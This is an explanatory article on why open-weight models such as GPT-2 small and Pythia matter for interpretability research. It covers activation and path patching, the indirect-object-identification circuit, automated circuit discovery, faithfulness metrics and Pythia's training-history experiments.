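# Open-weight language models as research platforms for interpretability and preference tuning

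## What open weights let a researcher do

Anyone can download an open-weight language model's parameters, its architecture and the code to run it. Users can run the model on their own hardware, inspect the numbers it computes along the way, and train it further. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a website or a programming interface (API). GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are open-weight, while the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed.

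Research on mechanistic interpretability and preference tuning relies heavily on open-weight models. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its output from its internal parts. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Much of the published work in both fields uses fairly small models that a university group can afford to run, so it is uncertain how far the findings hold for larger and newer models, and whether companies that keep their weights private gain anything from them.

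### Inside a language model

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models do this with a type of network called a transformer. The network's weights are numbers learned during training and arranged in large matrices, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation for any text.

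The computation runs through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. For each token position the network keeps a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, called its embedding. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, and the output of a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one can write the whole computation at a position as a sum:

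final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention blocks + outputs of all MLPs

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the residual stream of the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them. An MLP works on each position alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, summarise its role as largely transforming features and often retrieving facts.

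At the end, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, that token is about seven times as probable. Since the final vector is a sum and the last matrix acts on it linearly, each token's score is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum as one contribution from each attention head, one from each MLP and one from the original embedding.

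Researchers can start from this decomposition when they look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. But the decomposition covers only direct contributions. A head can also contribute indirectly by changing what later heads do, and researchers have to intervene on the model to detect this. Barez and colleagues also warn that a circuit may capture one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

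### The usual order of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer runs the network over an enormous collection of documents and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which may continue a question with three more questions because lists of questions are common in its training text.

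Instruction tuning then trains the base model on pairs of instructions and good answers. The procedure is much the same as in pretraining, but the texts are far fewer and more carefully selected.

Preference tuning usually follows. In its best-known early form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model made before this step.

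To find out what a training stage changes, a researcher wants the same model from before and after that stage, but a commercial chat service normally exposes only the finished product. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) describe three older OpenAI models that illustrate the stages: text-curie-001 is at its core a model that predicts text, text-davinci-002 also had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003 had both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning.

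### Four levels of access

Hu and Levy also ask whether a model has learned that an English verb agrees with its subject, a question simple enough to follow from one level of access to the next. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

Through a chat window, the researcher can only ask the model questions. In one of Hu and Levy's examples, the prompt is the beginning of a sentence followed by the question "What word is most likely to come next?" If the model replies "are", the correct verb, that is some evidence that it knows the grammatical rule. If it replies "is", it may have missed the rule, or it may follow the rule in its own writing but fail at answering questions about sentences, which is a separate skill.

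Hu and Levy measured how much a model's answers to prompts differ from the probabilities it assigns to words and sentences. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 generation, on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two words, judging single sentences and comparing two sentences. For each task they read the probabilities directly and also tried three kinds of question or instruction. The direct reading generally gave similar or better results. The less a prompt resembled next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Newer models handle such prompts far better, so the gap may well have shrunk. A wrong answer is still ambiguous, however, and Hu and Levy conclude that failures under prompting cannot prove that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

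Through an API, a program can ask the question thousands of times, with different nouns and settings. Some providers also return the probabilities of a few top tokens, so a researcher can compare "is" and "are" directly if both are among them. Providers can withdraw access to probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option to get the probability of an arbitrary token from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

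Some APIs have also offered limited fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples). A researcher could train a model on sentences with deliberately wrong agreement and see whether the error spreads to nouns that were not in the examples. In June 2025, OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 MB of data unless the customer requested more. It offered three training methods and three adjustable settings, and returned two loss curves and an accuracy figure. That is enough for experiments whose results appear in the model's output. One group used the service with 3,600 training examples to demonstrate the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to produce "B is A". The service did not show them what changed inside the model.

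With open weights, a researcher can read the exact probabilities a model gives "is" and "are" after any text, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and investigate how the model computes them. The architecture narrows the search. The model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", but the plural subject, "keys", is three words earlier. MLPs don't move information between positions, so if the model gets the verb right because of the subject, attention heads must have moved that information to "cabinet", in one or more steps.

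To find the attention heads that help a model choose between "is" and "are", a researcher runs the model once on "The keys to the cabinet" and once on "The key to the cabinet". In activation patching, the researcher then reruns the first prompt, replaces one head's output with its output from the second, and measures how much the score of "are" falls relative to "is". Repeating this for each head yields a list of candidates, and patching them in combination tests whether they work together. Access to the weights also lets the researcher train any part of the network with any loss function and record every weight before and after.

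**A fully open model** comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pythia and Olmo are the best-known examples. A researcher can count how often the training text contained a plural subject followed by a singular noun and then a verb. Running the two key sentences through successive checkpoints would show when the preference for "are" appeared. With enough computing power, the researcher could also repeat the training without such sentences. None of this is possible with the final weights alone, because they hold very little information about the course of training.

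### What researchers did with the weights

The most systematic count of how researchers use this access comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers chose eight families of open-weight models, mainly by downloads and leaderboard appearances on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They searched a database of over 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of the families in the title or abstract. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers with at least two citations.

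The initial set had 557 entries from 516 different papers. Annotators removed entries that only mentioned a model or only prompted one, since prompting does not require access to the weights. They kept 258 entries, from 242 different papers, in which the researchers did something that needed the weights. Four model families account for 223 of the 258: Mistral (66), Llama 2 (58), Llama 3 (50) and GPT-2 (49).

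Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of these papers. A paper could fall into several categories, and 27% examined a model's internals, such as its weights, activations, attention patterns or gradients. Researchers compressed a model to run on less hardware in 27% of the papers and modified one in some other way in 16%. About 8% continued a model's pretraining, and about 8% merged models. Most of the fine-tuning was fairly ordinary, in that 149 of the 174 fine-tuning papers introduced new, usually labeled data to a model.

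Among roughly 200 papers that named the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, Miller and colleagues found 129 that used them, all by prompting. None fine-tuned a closed model. A separate, targeted search found eight papers that did, all through OpenAI's API and on models of the GPT-3 generation.

The 67% and the 27% are shares of papers that the annotators selected because they needed weights, so they do not measure how common fine-tuning or interpretability is in research on open-weight models generally. The frequencies in the open and closed samples are also not comparable, because the annotators counted prompting as use of a closed model but treated it as grounds for exclusion from the open sample. The comparison supports the claim that researchers use downloadable models in many ways and, in the papers CSET read, use closed models in almost only one way.

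The selection would also miss a highly cited paper that used Llama 2 but named it only in the methods section. It uses citations as a measure of importance, which favours older papers and well-known groups. The papers run only to 2024 and the model families only to April of that year, so Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are missing. Pythia and Olmo are missing too, because the criteria were popularity and performance, and people choose those two for their training records. The count of papers that examine model internals may therefore leave out some of the work that depends most on openness.

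The range of research that requires open weights has changed at least once. When the annotators did their work, OpenAI's service did not offer direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF, and they counted DPO as a use of open weights. By June 2025 the service offered it, with little room for customisation. Annotators repeating the exercise then might have judged that a few more papers could be done through an API, but they would still have classified the papers on activations and circuits as needing open weights.

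### When open weights are enough

Judging whether the conclusions hold is harder than counting uses. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking what a scientist must assume about a model for an experiment on it to be meaningful. It identifies three problems with closed models.

Michaelov and colleagues call the first problem the versioning problem. An experiment on a model today is informative about that model tomorrow only if the model hasn't changed. Developers update their products, sometimes without notice, and retire old versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of identifying prime numbers, on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test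 on them. Downloaded weights do not change, but results can still vary with hardware, software versions and numerical precision, so careful researchers report these along with the download date.

Open weights also let a researcher run the language model on its own and see which results come from it. A commercial chatbot combines a language model with a hidden instruction from the developer, filters, web search, perhaps a calculator, and a procedure for picking words from the model's probabilities. If the chatbot continues "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, or does well in arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell which component is responsible. Comparing two such products shows which performed better at the time, but little about why.

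The third problem is information restriction, which Hu and Levy's example partly illustrated. Michaelov and colleagues add an example about common sense, in which a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test the model by checking whether it gives "leaves" (unusual but possible) a higher probability than "water" (impossible). The model's single most likely word doesn't reveal either probability. As far as Michaelov and colleagues know, no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 has offered the probabilities of words that the user selects, and none provides internal states.

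From this they derive a verdict for each type of research goal:

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Generate solutions that a person can check | Enough | Enough |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle | Enough |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Enough |
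| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

"Only in principle" means that the provider would first have to fix at least one of the three problems, for instance by guaranteeing lasting access to exact versions. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model strictly, as a system that takes in text and puts out text. An API that lets users name a dated version and returns some probabilities is slightly better than their worst case, but they argue that these features do not generally solve the problems.

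The last row is marked "sometimes" because open weights are not always enough even for mechanistic work, where they seem most obviously sufficient. A researcher can use the weights to find which heads in a given model carry the plural from "keys" to the verb. Weights alone are not enough to explain why the model has those heads, which may require the training data, the checkpoints or the gradients from training. To test whether the heads are an accident of one training run, a researcher also needs several copies of the model trained from different random starting values, and few developers release them. Undisclosed training data complicates ordinary evaluation too. If the test sentences were in the training text, a good score may show only memorization, which is hard to rule out with weights alone.

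Running an open-weight model takes hardware and skill, which is an obstacle for many groups. Michaelov and colleagues argue that cheap access to a closed model is not worthwhile if the inferences are unreliable. They point to shared facilities such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

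Michaelov and colleagues have a weaker answer to the complaint that only closed models reach the highest performance. They reply that such claims need convincing evidence before anyone relies on them, and that reported scores alone are a poor reason to choose a closed model. This reply is fair but incomplete. Miller and colleagues note that researchers who study behaviour at the frontier need access to the strongest models, which have tended to be closed. If a behaviour occurs only in those models, a researcher cannot study it by patching a small open-weight model. Michaelov and colleagues do accept closed models for some purposes, such as studying how people respond to the products they use and documenting harms, where a single confirmed case can matter.

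## GPT-2 small and the circuit for completing names

Much of the published work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Patching every head once on one prompt takes 144 runs, which is quick on a single graphics card. The model writes English well enough to have behaviours worth explaining, and its weights were available long before open-weight models reached ChatGPT's quality. Many researchers use TransformerLens, a Python library by Neel Nanda that loads open-weight models and lets the user record or overwrite any activation.

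Having so many groups study the same model also helps. Once one group has explained a behaviour in detail, others can try new methods on it and see whether they reach the same answer. For GPT-2 small, most of them use the explanation by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, of how the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues compare narrow, detailed studies like theirs to work on model organisms in biology, which often leads to discoveries about other species.

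### The task and its score

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure solves the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects and putting the two names in either order. They measured the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as grammar that calls for a name, cancels out. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and "Mary" scored higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

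The measure ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, and stricter scoring gives lower accuracy. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored the word the model generates and found that GPT-2 small was right on 92% of their prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts on which the model fails, reports 79.7%. So the circuit explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not fully why it writes "Mary" rather than some other word.

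### Activation patching and path patching

Patching needs a second prompt that lacks the information of interest. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no right answer, but the grammar is the same.

Activation patching works here as it did for "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher reruns the Mary prompt but replaces one head's output with that head's output from the Naomi prompt. If the logit difference falls, the answer depended on what the head had computed about the names. But the head's output reaches every later layer, so the drop doesn't show whether the head affects the answer directly or only by changing what later heads do.

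Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the Mary prompt again with the sender's output from the Naomi prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, so that no other head can relay the change, and let the MLPs recompute. Save what arrives at the receiver.
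3. Run the Mary prompt once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The receiver can be the final vector, from which the model computes its scores, or the query, key or value of a particular head. (The value is what a head copies from a position once it attends there.)

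### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output, patching the direct route from each head to the final scores. Only three heads gave a large drop, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). At the last word, "to", these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the model's internal vectors for many names through each head's weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads Name Mover Heads.

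Wang and colleagues used path patching to find what steers the Name Movers to "Mary" and away from "John". With the Name Movers' queries as the receiver, they found four earlier heads. When they patched all four, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they named the four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). These heads attend mostly to the second "John", so even earlier heads must have written information there that the name is a repeat. Two more rounds of path patching found those heads.

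The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | The word before this one was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | second "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | The same, by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | "to" | A signal to avoid "John", sent to the Name Movers' queries |
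| Name Mover | 3 | "to" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | "to" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | "to" | A higher score for "Mary", mostly when the Name Movers are missing |

Induction heads, which researchers already knew about, find an earlier occurrence of the current word, attend to the word after it, and usually help the model predict that this word will follow again. In this circuit, their output instead points to the first "John", so a head's usual function is not enough to tell us what it does in a given task. Wang and colleagues speculate that the Negative Name Movers limit the penalty for wrong predictions during training by lowering the model's confidence.

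The most exact finding concerns the S-Inhibition Heads, which send two signals: avoid this position, and avoid this name. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal intact. The results nearly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

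Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from unrelated names. With the position signal reversed and the name signal intact, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". The formula's average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the Backup Name Movers. When they removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because these heads took over. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of the network, but they did not test this. Such backups make removal experiments harder to interpret, because a head can produce most of an effect and still seem unnecessary when researchers remove it.

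The circuit includes no MLPs because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm. Removing all of them changed the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads do not perform the task alone.

### Faithful, incomplete, minimal

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by running it without the rest of the model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names, a procedure called mean ablation. The average preserves information shared by all the prompts, such as that a name comes next, but removes information about which name it is. They also kept each head in the circuit active only at the word positions where the circuit uses it. They wrote F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit, and set three criteria.

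**Faithfulness** compares F(C) with F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the circuit, C, and the full model, M, to remain similar after the same set of heads, K, is removed from both. For every K inside the circuit, the gap between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets that widen the gap, adding one head at a time, and found some with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The heads in these sets come from several classes and have no obvious common function.

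**Minimality** requires each head in the circuit to affect the result, at least once certain other heads have been removed. All 26 heads met this criterion, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Faithfulness alone proves little about a circuit. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, leaving out all backup and negative heads, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit of 26. It did worse than the full circuit when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they chose the heads to remove by targeted search, both circuits failed about equally badly.

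The circuit also predicts that if the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", a second mention of "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" a third time instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. These results support the central claim about how the model does the task, although Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

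### Automating the search

Finding the 26 heads took many rounds of patching, with a person choosing each step. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates this search. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. GPT-2 small has about 33,000 of these edges.

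ACDC works backwards from the output to the input. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with the value it has on a prompt with unrelated names. After each removal, it measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If removing an edge increases the divergence by less than a preset threshold, ACDC removes it permanently.

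On 50 prompts from one IOI template, ACDC returned nine heads after eight minutes on one processor. All nine are among the 26 heads identified in the manual study, and they are sufficient for the task. At the threshold used, ACDC missed the Negative Name Movers. With a much lower threshold, it recovered them, along with many heads that the manual study does not mention.

ACDC's results also depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues measured agreement with the manual circuit by the area under a ROC curve, which is 1 if the method ranks every edge of the circuit above every other edge, and about 0.5 for guessing. ACDC scored 0.87 with the KL divergence, 0.59 when it optimised the logit difference, and 0.54 when it replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the manual circuit is an imperfect standard, because it probably includes some unnecessary edges and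 omits some important ones.

Newer attempts hand the whole investigation to an AI agent, but this circuit is so well known that an agent may have read about it rather than discovered it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a description of the circuit in which GPT-5 gives heads by number, though GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### How the ablation changes the score

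Miller, Chughtai and Saunders measured the 87% figure again in different ways. The choices they list include whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges, what to replace the removed values with, and whether to do so at every word or only where the circuit is supposed to be inactive. The seven earlier circuit studies they compared each used a different combination.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the median score to well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does. This case is the most worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular words, and ablating edges at those words tests that description most directly. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every word. Sentences with "John" first scored higher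 than sentences with "Mary" first.

The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 98%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders divided prompt by prompt and found wide variation, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

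A tiny transformer with a known program shows that this is more than sloppy measurement. The model computes the share of letters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the letters' positions. These are the same for every input, so swapping in values from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. But setting the connection to zero destroys the positions, which makes it seem essential. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders conclude that a circuit has no fixed score, or even a fixed "best" version, until the researcher specifies the ablation method. For IOI, mean ablation tests how the model chooses between names once it is going to output a name, while zero ablation also tests how it settles on a name at all.

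### Whether there is only one circuit

Even if researchers agree on the ablation and find a circuit that passes, a different circuit might pass too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one value for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit, including one that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

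Many different circuits inside this network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit was consistent with several ways of assigning logical steps to neurons. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both passed the usual causal test, in which changing a step of the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons, and each passed it in several places in the network.

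Nobody can check every circuit in GPT-2 small, so as a partial substitute Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for IOI and tested whether discovery methods could find its edges. The best method scored 0.81 on the ROC measure. Patching every edge separately scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random choice, even though the same method gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. They suggest two reasons for the low score. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and effects measured one edge at a time may not add up when many edges are removed at once. In either case, high faithfulness in one model does not guarantee that a method finds the true circuit in another.

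That test is part of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which also repeats the name task on three newer open-weight models. The benchmark scores each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. It reports the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best.

| Model | Correct name generated | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
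| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The largest model generates the correct name least often, perhaps because it more often continues with another plausible word. In all four models, a small share of the connections is enough to reproduce the preference for one name over the other. The best methods on the newer models are forms of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections in a few runs and so remains practical when exact patching would take too much compute. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

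These scores do not show that Llama or Gemma has Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads. Mueller and colleagues examined individual heads only in GPT-2 small, where they confirmed that the position and name signals are separable, since three of the four S-Inhibition Heads mainly carry the position and head 8.10 carries the name. They left the search for corresponding heads in the other models to later entrants. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues had found that some of the heads that directly affect the answer did not attend to either name, so even a closely related model may do the task somewhat differently.

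Two papers suggest that the problem of multiple circuits extends beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also cites evidence that one Name Mover Head can carry quite different internal signals in different sentence templates while its overall role stays the same. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which studies individual MLP neurons, found that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and rarer when it is high. In one of its experiments, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

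*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were similar not only across examples of a task but also across unrelated tasks, largely because they shared the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. These problems apply less to the IOI circuit, since it contains no MLPs and path patching tied each class of heads to a particular step. Several independent kinds of experiment support the roles of the Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, but the exact list of 26 heads is much less certain. Wang and colleagues picked the eight backup heads with an effect-size cutoff that they call arbitrary, though they note that the exact choice hardly changes how the circuit behaves.

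## Pythia and Olmo: models released with their training history

OpenAI published GPT-2's final weights, but not its training text or any earlier checkpoints. Researchers can find the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, but they cannot tell when those heads appeared or whether training on different text would also have produced them.

Answering either question takes the checkpoints, training text and code of a fully open model.

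### The design of Pythia

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a family of models made for such questions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the work. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has one version trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and another trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

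Within each version, all eight models were trained on the same text in the same order, at about 2.1 million tokens per step for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens in total. At step 20,000, for example, the smallest and largest models have been trained on exactly the same text, so any difference between them comes from size and the few settings that vary with it.

The Pythia team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. Of the other model families they compared, GPT-Neo had 30 checkpoints, BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2. The Pythia team also published a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at any step. Word counts from the whole Pile would differ slightly from what the models saw, because training ended before they had gone through all 334 billion of its tokens.

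The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the Pythia models trained on it made about one and a half passes through the data. Researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass begins. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on standard benchmarks, although earlier papers had reported one.

The Pythia team put consistency ahead of performance and retrained the whole family of models to remove small differences in batch size and learning rate between them. Training took 544,280 A100 GPU-hours in total, half of them for the first, discarded round. The models still performed about as well as OPT and BLOOM models of similar size.

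### Memorisation, frequency and pronouns

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the Pythia models memorised text from late in training more often. Some researchers expected this because a model has less time to absorb late text into its general representations. The team gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorised sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected from independent events at a constant rate, which suggests that a sequence's position in training had little effect on whether it was memorised.

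They conclude that training order has little effect on memorisation. If so, a developer cannot keep a model from memorising a private document by placing it early or late in training. They still suggest placing sensitive text at the beginning, so that the developer can notice unwanted memorisation before training ends. They judged the fit from a plot, which could hide a slight trend, and they chose the length of 32 tokens largely arbitrarily.

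Their next experiment concerned how often a term occurs in the training text. The models answered multiplication questions such as "What is 24 times 13?", and the team counted how often the first number had occurred in the text that each checkpoint had read. They then compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in percentage points was:

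| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The smallest models hardly learn to multiply, so the gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers can only be small. Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after step 65,000, when frequency begins to matter in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The change looks more gradual in the multiplication results, especially for the 12B model. These results also don't prove that frequency causes the gap, because frequent numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by.

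For the experiment on gendered pronouns, the team took models of four sizes trained on deduplicated data, went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the text. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 21%. Starting from a checkpoint requires much less compute than training from scratch. For the 6.9B model, the last 7% takes roughly 2,300 processor-hours, compared with 33,500 for the full run.

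The WinoBias test measures which pronoun a model picks for an occupation in a sentence. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The change lowered the score at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring anti-stereotypical ones. Bias also fell on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, though those scores fluctuated during training. General language ability declined only slightly.

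Only the pronouns differed, so they caused the change in scores. It is less clear that the models' associations between gender and occupation weakened. A model recently trained on almost only feminine pronouns may favour "her" everywhere, and on a balanced test, always choosing "her" would score about 0.5.

### Which parts of a circuit persist

Pythia's checkpoints also allow a new test of the GPT-2 small circuits, whose exact heads are uncertain. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks include completing a sentence with the right name and choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

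At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored every connection with a form of attribution patching, then selected the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. For the name task, they also used path patching to check what the attention heads do.

Models of different sizes learned each task after training on about the same amount of text. Name Mover Heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, as or just before the models became able to do the name task. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned this task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models were about as slow as the 160M model. Since all of them were trained on the same text in the same order, the shared timing may be due as much to the text as to how transformers learn.

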